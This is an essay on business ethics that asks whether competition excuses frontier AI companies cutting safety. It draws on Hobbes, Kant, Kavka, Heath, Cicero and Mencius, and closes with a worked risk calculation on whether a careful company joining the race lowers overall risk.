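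Hobbes's reply covers cases in which the other side has already done its part, or in which someone can enforce the agreement. He grants that treachery may turn out well, but argues that nobody can reasonably count on that. No one survives without allies, and allies will keep a person who thinks it sensible to cheat them only if they fail to notice, a mistake he cannot safely rely on. Anyone who seizes power by treachery also teaches others how to take it back.

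Suppose two AI companies agree to stop training larger models for three months, and one stops first. The other could use the time to get ahead. Hobbes's reply to the fool, that people who break agreements lose allies they need, is a good one if the companies will need each other's trust again, for example to agree on the next pause. It is weaker if a three-month lead would let the winner stay ahead permanently, because the winner might then never need an ally again. The fool had this kind of prize in mind. A company therefore has the least self-interested reason to keep the agreement if it believes the race can be won permanently.

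Hobbes also rejects the view, held by some of his contemporaries, that promises to heretics or habitual promise-breakers do not count. He argues that a fault serious enough to release you from an agreement should have stopped you from making it. By the same reasoning, a company that signs a joint pledge with a rival it already considers reckless cannot later give that recklessness as its reason for leaving.

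### Kant on people who plead necessity

In 1793 Immanuel Kant published an essay on the saying that something may be true in theory but does not work in practice, which he thought especially harmful when people apply it to duty. One of his examples is a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. Kant argues that saving your own life is a duty only if you can do it without committing a crime, but the duty not to kill someone who is doing you no harm is unconditional. The man therefore did wrong and had no right to the plank, though he may escape punishment. Kant thought it would be absurd for the law to threaten him with death, since he faced death anyway.

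Two years later Kant addressed politicians who plead necessity, in *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to his essay on ending war. He contrasts a "moral politician", who uses only political methods that morality allows, with a "political moralist", who invents a morality to suit his interests. The political moralist presents himself as a realist and says that people will never do what peace requires, so it would be foolish to act as if they might.

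Kant objects that this kind of realism "may itself occasion the evil which it prophesies", because rulers who believe people are incapable of doing right stop attempting reform. He also suspects the motives behind it. One trick he attributes to such politicians is denying guilt for an attack and blaming human nature, on the ground that the other side would have attacked if they had not. He thinks our most dangerous opponent is the part of ourselves that offers "the weakness of human nature as justification for every transgression". Executives who stand to become very rich by hurrying have good reason to distrust their conclusion that they have no choice.

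Kant's test, whether you could want everyone to act on your principle, has the problem Glover illustrated with a country that disarms alone. Salomon (2025) argues in *What If Everyone Did That?* that moral theorists took a good objection to free-riders, who benefit from a rule while breaking it, and mistakenly applied it to every act. Hobbes's warning about becoming prey is a reply to the same kind of theory.

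Kant does allow a state to put off reforming a despotic constitution if the constitution makes it stronger against its enemies and other states might conquer it. Its rulers must still accept that reform is necessary and keep working towards it. This is close to Hobbes's constant endeavour, but the two disagree about what a threatened party may do in the meantime. Hobbes holds that nothing is unjust where no common power exists, and that people may use any means of defence they judge necessary, whereas Kant holds that those in power must respect other people's rights, however great the sacrifice. A company that followed Kant might put off an expensive reform until its rivals were ready, but it could not lie to the public about the danger while it waited.

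### Duties to rivals and duties to everyone else

Kant's political moralist also argues that when two states that both ignore the law attack each other, neither treats the other unjustly, since each gets what it deserves. That is plausible as an account of what the two governments can complain about to each other, but it doesn't justify the harm they do to the farmers whose fields they fight over.

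Some duties are duties to rivals, and these often rest on reciprocity. Companies owe their competitors fairly little. *Competition Wrongs* describes the accepted view that a firm is not accountable to rivals it drives out of business with a better product or price. But companies can take on further duties to each other by agreement. Suppose two AI developers promise each other not to start any training run above a certain size before March. If one starts such a run in January, it has little ground to complain when the other starts one in February.

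Other duties are owed to third parties, the people outside the competition who bear its risks. Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes recommends lethal combinations of medicines, and knows that a rival's model does the same. The developer owes its users a warning and a fix. The rival's silence does not reduce that duty, because the users made no deal that depended on the rival's behaviour and had no control over it.

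A single act of restraint can involve duties to both a rival and the public. Suppose two developers agree to wait until March because they need the time to make their models safe. If one starts in January, the other no longer owes it the delay, but its duty to the public remains. Waiting may now achieve less, since the public will face much of the danger anyway. The second developer could then reasonably revise its plans, but its reason would have to be that the new plan protects people at least as well, not that the rival broke the agreement.

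In *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), Kavka applies Hobbes to business and draws a similar distinction. He imagines two enemies stuck in a lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Pointing a loaded gun at someone is normally wrong, but each may keep his raised for as long as the other does. Kavka calls this a defensive violation, because it protects someone from losing out to people who break the rule. An offensive violation takes advantage of people who keep the rule, and is simply wrong.

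Kavka allows a company to commit defensive violations only if there is no effective law against the conduct, rivals really could destroy the company, and its destruction would threaten the vital interests of its owners or employees. He also requires the interests the company is defending to outweigh the harm it does to bystanders, a restriction he thinks Hobbes overlooked. For example, if two men are pointing guns at each other in a lift full of children who could die in a shoot-out, it is no longer clear that either man may keep his gun raised.

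They also have to outweigh the harm to honest competitors. A company that cuts corners because one rival does gains an advantage over every rival that still takes care, so it becomes a free-rider while trying to avoid being the victim of one. Kavka thinks leading firms have a special responsibility to keep to the standard, because others are more likely to copy them. All the frontier AI companies are leading firms in this sense.

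The weak point in Kavka's account is the distinction between defence and attack. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, report the philosopher Joseph Heath's objection that everyone in such a contest regards their own moves as defensive and everyone else's as offensive, so the distinction mostly makes people feel entitled to break the rules. Whether a model gives lethal advice, by contrast, does not depend on what its developer believed about a competitor's intentions.

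### When is "everyone's doing it" a justification?

In *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991), Ronald Green tried to set out when widespread bad practice makes it right to join in. He was looking for a justification, not an excuse. His five conditions concern the following points:

- **Harm to yourself.** Refusing to join in would unavoidably do you serious harm.
- **Harm you do.** Joining in would not itself seriously harm others.
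- **Encouragement.** Joining in would not lead more people to behave this way.
- **Discouragement.** Refusing would not lead others to stop.
- **Harm from refusing.** Refusing would unavoidably do other people even more harm than joining in.

Green counts going out of business as unavoidable harm. He also asks what would follow if everybody knew that such conduct was acceptable, so a shortcut is not justified merely because nobody will find out about it. The condition about harm from refusing is not enough by itself either, because giving in to a threat encourages others to make threats. Green thinks Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe appealed to this condition when they argued that cooperating would prevent something worse. He considers their logic valid, but notes that events usually proved them tragically mistaken about the facts.

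Kavka describes a case in which the duty to report honestly comes close to lapsing. Italian companies at the time reported 30 to 70% less profit than they had made, and the tax office treated the figure as an opening bid. When the Italian subsidiary of an American bank reported its true profits, it paid more than its fair share. The low figures didn't really deceive anyone, and one honest return did not change the system. An AI company might offer a similar defense for advertising its best score from several attempts at a benchmark, if all its rivals do so and expert buyers allow for it. That defense would not cover leaving a failed test out of a safety report, because readers have no way to correct for the omission.

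Richard De George's reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), points out that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if ten just men lived there, and did not argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did. But Green's conditions would excuse few of the bad practices that spread through an industry, because most of them harm people outside it and each new participant makes it easier for the next to join.

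### Fair shares

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy (2000) defends a different limit on what we owe when others do nothing. Suppose extreme poverty would end if every well-off person gave £500 a year, but nine in ten give nothing. A strict consequentialist might ask the tenth person for £5,000 or more. Murphy thinks this is unfair to the people who comply. He sees helping others as a shared project, so what it demands of one person should not rise because someone else fails to contribute. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes Murphy's complaint, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share", and rejects his approach. Rescue cases make Murphy's view hard to accept. If two children are drowning and the only other adult on the beach walks away, few of us would think you could go home after saving one.

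An AI company could try to use Murphy's idea to its advantage. A developer that spends six weeks on testing would not fall behind if its rivals tested too, but it may lose the lead if they do not. The company could therefore claim that its rivals' neglect has made taking care a greater burden, and that it is bearing more than its share.

But Murphy's principle is about beneficence, the duty to make other people better off, which is different from the duty to make sure your own product does not kill anyone. The principle could spare a careful company only the duty to make up for what others fail to do. If a rival releases a model that finds flaws in hospital software and warns nobody, the careful company might do well to help the hospitals, but on Murphy's view it need not take over the rival's whole share of that work. Murphy's view still does not support contributing nothing because others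 contribute nothing.

The company may still have a fair complaint. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* suggests that obeying the law is arguably an unfair burden when compliance is expensive, competition is tight and rivals break the law with impunity. But the company should take that complaint to its rivals and to the government that fails to enforce the law against them. It has no grounds for passing the burden on to the people the law protects.

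### A promise to match

Conditional commitments are promises to keep to a standard only as long as rivals do. Some AI companies' policies already contain versions of them. In a simple version, a company would promise to match its rivals' safeguards and never exceed them.

For some safeguards, it is defensible to say that the duty lapses when rivals ignore it. Karnofsky thinks security against hostile states might require a years-long pause. A company that stopped for that long on its own could well go under, and if a state's spies could steal a similar model from a competitor, the pause would protect hardly anyone. Such a case would largely meet Green's conditions. The same defence does not work for a filter that stops a model from helping people make biological weapons. A company can run one without going out of business, and removing it because a rival has none could get people killed and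 would encourage the next company to do the same. Murphy's principle does not help the company here either, since the filter stops the company's own product from doing harm.

Matching also has a practical flaw, because companies see only part of each other's precautions. Suppose two developers each test their models for twelve weeks but see only five-sixths of each other's testing. Each matches what it sees, so in the next round both test for ten weeks. After four rounds they test for less than six weeks, although neither has cheated or wanted a lower standard. And since both have promised never to exceed the other, neither can be the first to raise it again.

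A better promise would separate what the company owes to the public from what it owes to its rivals. It would set a minimum that covers the dangers its own models create and holds whatever competitors do. Above that minimum, the company could make its promises conditional on what rivals do, particularly for steps that achieve little unless everyone takes them. Hobbes would also want the company to press for an outside authority. Heath argues that firms in an industry that regularly exploits gaps in the rules have a duty to lobby for better ones. Competition does not excuse a company from this duty because, as Silver and Garofalo point out, lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a firm at a disadvantage.

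### Cargo in a storm

A company that cannot justify what it did may still plead that it was forced. Aristotle discusses such cases in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, including that of a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would ordinarily choose to do this, but any sensible person would do it to save the crew. Aristotle calls such acts mixed. They are partly forced but closer to voluntary, since the captain does choose, and chooses well given the storm.

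In other cases a person does wrong under a strain that no human being could withstand, and Aristotle thinks we should pardon them. But he adds that there are perhaps some acts that nothing can force us to do, and that we should die in agony before doing them. He finds it ridiculous that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claims to have been compelled to kill his mother. Aristotle doesn't list these acts, but knowingly releasing a model that would help someone start a deadly epidemic must be a strong candidate.

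A company that cuts safety testing to survive reverses the choice of Aristotle's ship captain, who throws cargo overboard in a storm to save lives. The company puts lives at risk to save what is mostly property. AI companies also chose to enter the race, so they are partly responsible for the pressure they face. Aristotle mentions a law based on similar reasoning, which doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk because the offender could have stayed sober.

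They might reply that a company can die too, and that people can lose their livelihoods when it does. Kavka partly agrees. He thinks a company has no significant right to survive for its own sake, but may have one derived from the interests of owners and employees whose lives its collapse would seriously damage. Silver and Garofalo are stricter. They argue that in a country with working courts and unemployment benefits, the end of a firm does not usually threaten its people's vital interests, so the firm cannot derive a right to survive from them. It could appeal to self-preservation only if its survival mattered morally apart from its effects on people. Some philosophers believe this, but many who hold that companies can be responsible for their acts deny that companies have such rights, because companies cannot feel anything. The argument from people's interests is especially weak for a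 frontier AI company, because its researchers could move to a rival and most of its investors would lose money they knew they were risking.

If a company's survival matters in itself, Silver and Garofalo would excuse wrongdoing that is necessary to avoid a competitive disadvantage that threatens the company's survival. The firm would have to show that no less harmful strategy would have worked. Companies tend to overestimate how often they lack a less harmful option. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, told the Irish parliament in 2015 that if his bank had stopped lending during the property boom, competitors would have taken its borrowers within a week. But he also said that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did.

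Silver and Garofalo also suggest that society may have lost the standing to blame firms for what they do under competitive pressure, because it set up the market and benefits from it. This may apply to governments that encourage the race, but it hardly applies to people in countries with no frontier company and no say in the rules, who would also suffer in a disaster.

Someone with a good excuse for causing a loss still has a duty to help make up for it. Under an ancient maritime rule that Roman law adopted, when a captain threw one merchant's goods overboard to save the ship, everyone whose property survived had to share the loss. Silver and Garofalo likewise hold that an excused firm would still have to compensate the people it harmed. A company can do this for a faulty product, but it could not compensate for a catastrophe that killed a million people.

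## Does business have its own, looser ethics?

A company that asks to be excused admits that it did wrong. Many people in business would not admit that. They would say that hard dealing is part of commerce, that everyone involved knows this, and that a firm has nothing to apologise for if it stays within the rules. If this defence works, a company could use it even if all its competitors behaved well.

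### Bluffing at cards

Albert Carr gave the best-known version of the argument in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. He compared business to poker. A player who bets heavily on a bad hand misleads everyone at the table, but nobody calls her a liar, because they all know that bluffing is part of the game. Carr thought that executives who mislead the people they deal with are in the same position. A teaching outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, summarizes his conclusion that business has its own ethics, that people in business act rightly as long as they obey the letter of the law, and that judging them by the rules of private life is a mistake.

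The comparison fits some negotiations well. Suppose an AI company's buyer tells a chip supplier that she can't pay more than $2 billion, when she could pay $2.2 billion. The supplier's sales team doesn't assume that $2 billion is her real limit, and is probably hiding how large a discount it could offer. Neither side relies on the other's word, so neither has much to complain about.

Carr compares business to poker, but poker players choose to play, know the rules, and can lose only what they bet. According to the outline, other people may never have accepted the rules Carr describes, and nobody can simply opt out of business, since we all have to buy things and most of us need a job. A clinic manager who reads a developer's safety report may not know that she is supposed to be in a game. *Of Dice and Men* adds that Carr treats poker and games in general as interchangeable, although only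 some games involve bluffing.

Expecting to be deceived does not amount to agreeing to it. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. A used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to deceive her about the car's defects, but her expectation does not give the dealer a right to deceive her.

### The limits Friedman set

The economist Milton Friedman has a reputation for a similar view, but he set stricter limits than Carr. Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, argued that a chief executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. If she spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, he argued, she is spending other people's money on a cause of her own choosing. Friedman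 regarded this as a kind of tax, imposed by someone nobody had elected.

Friedman's executive must still follow the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and compete "without deception or fraud". Critics often leave these limits out. Elrick and Thies (2018, *The Social Responsibility of Business*) searched academic websites and got 4,980 results for the headline of Friedman's essay, but only 416 for the clause about staying within the rules of the game. An executive who found a legal way to mislead customers about a safety test could defend it with Carr's argument, but not with Friedman's.

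### A market without morality

The philosopher David Gauthier made the bolder theoretical claim that people don't need morality in a perfectly competitive market. *No Need for Morality* (Gauthier 1982) treats morality as a constraint that people need when pursuing their own gain would leave them all worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. This never happens in a perfectly competitive market, because once people have made every trade they want, nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier 1986) describes such a market as a "morally free zone".

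The conditions are demanding:

- **Ownership and freedom.** People own what they bring to the market and trade it without force or fraud.
- **Private goods.** One person's use of a good prevents anyone else from using it, as with food.
- **Mutual unconcern.** Traders take no interest in how well the other side does.
- **Certainty.** Everyone knows the technology and the prices, and no single buyer or seller can change a price.
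- **No externalities.** A trade affects nobody who did not choose to take part in it.

Gauthier did not think real markets meet these conditions, and he criticised earlier defenders of free markets for overlooking how common external effects are. He called a factory owner who pollutes the air a "parasite", because the owner makes other people bear part of the factory's costs. The owner would still be a parasite if the neighbours paid him to stop, since they would be paying for a cleaner way to get rid of his waste.

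An AI race fails the test of certainty especially badly. Gauthier compares each trader in a perfect market to Robinson Crusoe, who takes his island as he finds it and has no opponent whose moves he must predict. But in a race, a developer decides how long to test a model partly by guessing what a few rivals will do. It therefore can't claim that its rivals leave it no choice while also claiming the moral freedom of a perfect market, where no rival has that power.

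### What competition is for

Joseph Heath, whose objection to "defensive" rule-breaking came up earlier, accepts that competition loosens some moral rules and tries to work out which ones. His theory is known as the market failures approach.

He starts from the fact that competitors harm each other by doing what the rest of us want. Two petrol stations would both earn more if they kept their prices high. But each can win customers by charging slightly less. When one does, the other has to follow, and both end up with lower profits. For the owners this is a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law generally forbids them to escape it by agreeing on a price.

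Society keeps fuel sellers in the dilemma because other people benefit. Drivers pay less, and everyone can see from prices how scarce fuel is. Taking a rival's customers harms the rival, but Heath thinks it is permissible because these wider benefits outweigh the harm.

The permission therefore covers only the ways of competing that produce such benefits. A company may charge less, improve its product, or change its output. If it wins by other means, ordinary morality applies again. Similarly, a figure skater may practise harder than her rival but may not send someone to break the rival's knee.

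Heath's clearest example is from Hungary in 1994, shortly after the government had privatised food production. Paprika makers were grinding up old paint, much of it containing lead, and adding it to the spice to improve the colour. Others did the same to keep up. After an epidemic of lead poisoning, officials had to destroy all the paprika on sale in the country. Although the manufacturers were competing hard for profit, their customers were poisoned because they could not tell contaminated paprika from pure.

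Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up Heath's rule as "Do not exploit market failures." A market failure is a departure from the conditions that make competition benefit everyone. For example, a cost may fall on outsiders, a seller may know something the buyer does not, or a firm may be powerful enough to set its own prices. The law should prevent most of these failures, but it is too imprecise to prevent them all, and Heath thinks firms have a duty not to exploit those that remain. He first applied the theory to managers. Mejia and Mass, reviewing his 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists*, report that he now applies it to everyone who takes part in the economy, which would include an AI company's investors.

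### Undercutting a rival's price

Suppose an AI company charges $10 to check a batch of contracts, and a rival releases a model that does the same work for $8 because it needs fewer chips. The first company may lose most of its business. On Heath's view, the rival has still done nothing wrong, since customers pay less and the spare chips are free for other work.

Now suppose the rival charges $9 because it has saved $1 a batch by switching off the monitoring that stopped criminals from misusing its model. If the misuse costs strangers an average of $4 a batch, the full cost is $13, compared with $10 at the first company. Customers switch because they see only the $9 price. The rival has lowered its price by moving a cost onto other people, so Heath's permission does not cover this. The permission also would not cover selling at a loss to bankrupt competitors and then raising prices, because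 the aim would be market power.

Endörfer and Larue object that even an honest price cut can do terrible harm. They imagine a grower of red apples who has no savings and starves when buyers switch to a competitor's blue ones. There is no market failure, and the competitor gains only what she loses, so Heath cannot justify her starvation by the benefits of competition. A translator whose clients move to a cheap AI model faces a milder version of this harm. Heath answers that governments can redistribute some of the gains through taxes. It is reasonable to leave redistribution to governments, but a company that relies on this answer can hardly lobby against the taxes.

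### Hiding a known flaw

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a model that summarises patients' records. The developer knows that the model leaves out a drug allergy in one summary in 500, and that the hospital's trial was too small to reveal this. On Heath's view, keeping quiet would exploit the hospital's ignorance. But the developer might reply that it has told no lies, so it has not deceived anyone in Friedman's sense.

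Cicero discussed that reply in the third book of *On Duties*, which he wrote in 44 BC. In his example, an honest merchant brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. He knows that more grain ships are on their way, but the Rhodians do not. Cicero asks whether the merchant may say nothing and sell at famine prices.

Cicero presents the case as a dispute between two Stoic philosophers. Diogenes of Babylon thinks a seller must disclose any defects the law requires and must not trick anyone, but need not tell buyers everything they would like to know. He argues that not telling is different from concealing. His pupil Antipater thinks buyers should know whatever the seller knows, because people owe it to one another to serve the common good. Cicero agrees with Antipater about the merchant. He grants that silence is not always concealment, but thinks it is when, for your own profit,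 you keep people from knowing something they have an interest in knowing.

This may be too strict. Thirteen centuries later Thomas Aquinas held that the merchant does no injustice by staying silent, though telling would be more virtuous. The merchant also has an economic argument, since high prices reward whoever gets food to a starving city first. If the first merchant to arrive always had to announce the ships behind him, fewer might hurry next time. An AI company could make a similar defense if it sold annual contracts without mentioning that it would release a cheaper model next month.

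The hospital's situation is closer to another of Cicero's cases, in which a man sells a house that only he knows is unhealthy and full of rotten timber. The Rhodians paid too much for good grain, but the buyer of the house gets something worse than he thinks he is buying, and the extra money the seller makes by keeping quiet isn't a reward for doing anything useful. Cicero thinks this seller must speak up as well, and here it is much harder to disagree. The developer should tell the hospital about the missing allergies before it signs.

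### Putting strangers at risk

Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards that is good at finding flaws in water companies' software. Its customers know this and are happy with the product. The people who drink the water have bought nothing from the developer and cannot refuse the risk. Unlike Carr's poker players, they never agreed to the rules of the game. In Gauthier's terms the developer is a parasite, and in Heath's it is profiting from an externality.

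Friedman's view is harder to apply. One of his examples of misusing the owners' money was spending on pollution control beyond what the law requires, so an executive who followed him might seem obliged not to spend money on an AI risk the law does not yet cover. He also rejected the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He thought people who said this had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way without their agreement.

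However, taking care not to endanger people is different from charity. A landlord who spends rent on repairing a wall before it falls on the pavement is not making a donation. Shareholders have no right to profits that a company can make only by endangering strangers, so an executive who forgoes those profits takes nothing that belongs to them. Friedman's own ideal market supports this, because in it all cooperation is voluntary and anyone who does not benefit can stay out. If he thought it intolerable for an unelected executive to tax people, he should also have worried about one who puts their lives at risk.

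Endörfer and Larue point out that a polluting firm cannot work out the best level of pollution for society, because it would need to know how much everyone affected minds. An AI developer cannot work out the best level of risk for the same reason, and if it had to eliminate all risk, it could release nothing. Endörfer and Larue suggest an easier rule, that firms should not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A developer can apply this rule with the tests it already uses for dangerous abilities. If it skips those tests, it should not be able to claim the harm was unforeseeable.

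### A king asks about profit

A market can follow Heath's rules only if some people care about the rules for reasons other than profit. Gauthier notes that even Adam Smith let people pursue their own interests only if they did not violate the laws of justice. Someone has to uphold those laws and refuse to sell exemptions.

The *Mencius*, which records the conversations of a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, opens with this problem. King Hui of Liang has lost land to rival states, and his eldest son has died in one of the wars. He asks what Mencius has brought to profit his kingdom. Mencius asks why the king must talk about profit rather than benevolence and righteousness. He warns that if the king asks how to profit his state, the great families will ask how to profit their houses, everyone else will ask how to profit themselves, and their competition will endanger the state.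 He adds that the man who murders the ruler of a state with ten thousand chariots always comes from a house with a thousand. A tenth of the kingdom is a great deal, but someone who puts profit before righteousness will not be satisfied until he has seized the rest.

Mencius did not oppose trade, and elsewhere he advises rulers not to tax merchants' goods. He warns of what happens when the pursuit of profit spreads to the people whose job is to restrain it. Customers can cope with a seller who cares only about money if the inspector cares about something else. But if the outside expert who tests an AI model wants the developer to hire her again, and the official who reads her report hopes for a job there, nobody is left to protect the public from an unsafe model.

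In the first century AD, the philosopher Wang Chong complained that Mencius had not listened to a king's question about profit. The word could mean wealth, but it could also mean safety and well-being, which a king with hostile neighbours had good reason to want. Governments that want their own companies to lead in AI could likewise say they are seeking security. Wang Chong was probably right that Mencius should have considered what the king meant. But even when a government wants AI leadership for security, its contractors and officials may hear only that winning matters.

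### Laboratories or corporations?

People in the field often call frontier AI companies "labs", which suggests researchers working for the public good. The earlier forecast that these companies would drop inconvenient safety policies is part of a wider argument that we should treat them as ordinary profit-seeking corporations.

The argument is that training the most capable models is so expensive that only large technology companies and very rich investors can pay for it, and they want the best return they can get. If a developer gave up profit for safety, its backers could move their money and computing power to a less careful rival. So a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to behave like the others, however sincere its founders are. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes a similar view from former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, who said the companies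 are "trying to maximize their revenue."

On this view, we should also read a company's advice on regulation as lobbying, even if the employees who wrote it are sincere. But we don't have to distrust everything the company does. Customers want models that follow instructions and give accurate answers, so companies have commercial reasons to do much technical safety research. Distrust makes most sense when a rule would bind a company from outside or cost it a lot of money.

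The claim that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier is too strong, though. Leaders of a large company with few competitors have some freedom to act on their scruples, and investors have put billions into developers with declared social aims. Anthropic's record is mixed. It has given up time and military contracts to keep to its own standards, but it has also dropped its promise to pause. The profit motive is a good starting point for predicting what an AI company will do, and we can improve the prediction by looking at the company's record.

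We can expect worse conduct from AI developers if we think of them as ordinary corporations rather than labs, but that prediction doesn't make the conduct permissible or reduce what they owe the public. Drug makers are ordinary corporations too, and nobody thinks this entitles them to hide side effects.

### Does public benefit status change anything?

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Both are registered in Delaware, where the law requires directors of such companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors have wide discretion over that balance, and members of the public cannot sue them for getting it wrong.

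Public benefit corporation status weakens Friedman's objection to spending money on safety. He allowed that people might set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Anyone buying shares in a public benefit corporation can read its purpose in the charter first. Its chief executive can therefore delay a model to make it safer without spending the owners' money on a private cause, and she can't claim that her duty to shareholders forbids the delay.

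Every company has a duty not to endanger strangers, whatever its legal form. The charter adds something closer to a promise, because some employees and customers chose the company for its stated purpose. If the company ignores that purpose, they have a separate reason to complain.

Friedman shared Adam Smith's doubts about people who "affected to trade for the public good", and AI provides a particular reason for such doubts. A company that believes the world will be safer if it wins the race could cite the public benefit in its charter to justify skipping the same tests that an ordinary corporation would skip for money.

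## Is it better that a careful company gets there first?

Some people reject the other arguments from competition but accept a version of this one. They argue that because powerful AI is coming and is dangerous, a careful company should build it before a careless one does.

Plato's *Republic* gives an ancient form of the argument. In the first book, Socrates explains why a good person would agree to govern. Good people don't want to be paid for it and don't care about honours, so they have to be compelled. The worst penalty for refusing, he says, is to be ruled by someone worse.

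But a company that enters the AI race adds a competitor, which may make the others hurry, whereas an office in Plato's city exists whether or not a good person fills it. Plato's good rulers also gain nothing they want from ruling, and Socrates adds that people think it dishonourable to seek office before being compelled. AI founders volunteered, and the rewards are enormous. After Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) doubted that the company's board would defy major investors if their interests conflicted with society's. Founders can be both rich and sincere, but people who profit from taking part are poorly placed to judge whether staying out would be worse.

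### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) describes a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it too fast. He thinks that refusing would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start competing on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

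In his November essay, Amodei explains how one company's good practice is supposed to spread. Many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

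Amodei denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits to a "real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

### When does taking part lower the risk?

Suppose a rival would build powerful AI alone, with a 10% risk of disaster. If a careful company enters the race and wins, the risk is 6%. If it enters and loses, the risk is 14%, because the competition made the rival hurry. With an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 10%, the same as if the company had stayed out. So entering lowers the risk only if the company's chance of winning is above 50%. The risk falls to 9.2% if that chance is 60%, and rises to 10.8% if it is 40%.

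A careful company lowers the overall risk by joining the race only if its chance of winning is greater than (h − r)/(h − c), where r is the risk if the rival builds alone, h is the risk if a hurried rival wins, and c is the risk if the careful company wins.

| Assumption | Rival alone (r) | Careful company wins (c) | Hurried rival wins (h) | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 6% | 14% | More than 50% |
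| The rival hardly hurries | 10% | 6% | 11% | More than 20% |
| The rival hurries a lot | 10% | 6% | 20% | More than 71% |
| The company is extremely careful | 10% | 2% | 14% | More than 33% |
| The company's care slips | 10% | 9% | 14% | More than 80% |
| The company ends up no more careful than the rival was | 10% | 10% | 14% | No chance is high enough |
| The rival copies enough safeguards to cancel out the hurry | 10% | 6% | 10% | Any chance at all |

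In this example, not hurrying the rival helps more than the company being extremely careful itself. Cutting the company's own risk from 6% to 2% lowers the chance of winning it needs from 50% to 33%, while cutting the rival's extra risk from four percentage points to one lowers it from 50% to 20%.

A company already in the race faces a different calculation, because its rivals have sped up and may not slow down if it leaves. If leaving would reduce the rival's risk only from 14% to 12%, staying is safer as long as the company has more than a 25% chance of winning. So someone can consistently think that founding the company was a mistake and that it should now stay in the race.

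### Does a careful company make others hurry?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a race to the top on safety, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he finds Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". He also points out, and Amodei accepts, that a company in second place can still get rivals to raise their standards. A careful company could then keep much of its influence while doing less to speed up AI development.

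Companies copy each other's technical advances. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Other developers had been exploring similar ideas, but they invested far more once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model within five months. A careful company that demonstrates a new ability likewise spares its rivals from having to find out for themselves whether it is possible.

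The argument can also make the careful company hurry. In the Oxford race model, the more teams mind losing, the more they cut safety, and "better us than them" is a reason to mind losing. A company that keeps telling its staff how terrible a rival's victory would be may make them less willing to wait for a test result.

### What have rivals copied?

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies also added filters to block help with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such frameworks.

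Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and its example was probably not the only reason other companies adopted safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments they would write one. But Anthropic had already shown that a developer could publish such a policy and still compete, which must have made it easier for governments to ask for that promise.

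Rivals have been slower to copy the difficult parts. More than two years after Anthropic's first framework, the AI Safety Index still gave very low marks to most of the companies it graded. Rivals can also follow a leader that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to loosen its policy in 2026 as an excuse to weaken theirs, without adding the risk reports and roadmaps that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

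Recruitment is also a less reliable signal than Amodei suggests. Mowshowitz likes the practice overall, but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values, so rivals may get a false impression of what researchers care about. Recruits also can't reward a company for precautions they can't see. A researcher comparing two offers knows which company publishes its safety research, but can hardly tell which one a foreign intelligence service could steal from.

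Copying therefore seems to work best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap. If copying reduced the hurried rival's risk from 14% to 13%, the careful company would need a 43% chance of winning instead of 50%, so its chance of winning would still matter.

### Does care survive being in front?

The company's 6% risk in the example assumes it stays as careful when it is winning as it was when it decided to enter. That may be true of a company with a year's lead, which has time to wait for its tests, but a company three weeks ahead is under almost as much pressure as the company behind it. If half of the careful company's wins are narrow, and its risk is 10% in those cases and 6% in the rest, its average risk when it wins is 8%, so it needs to win two-thirds of the time.

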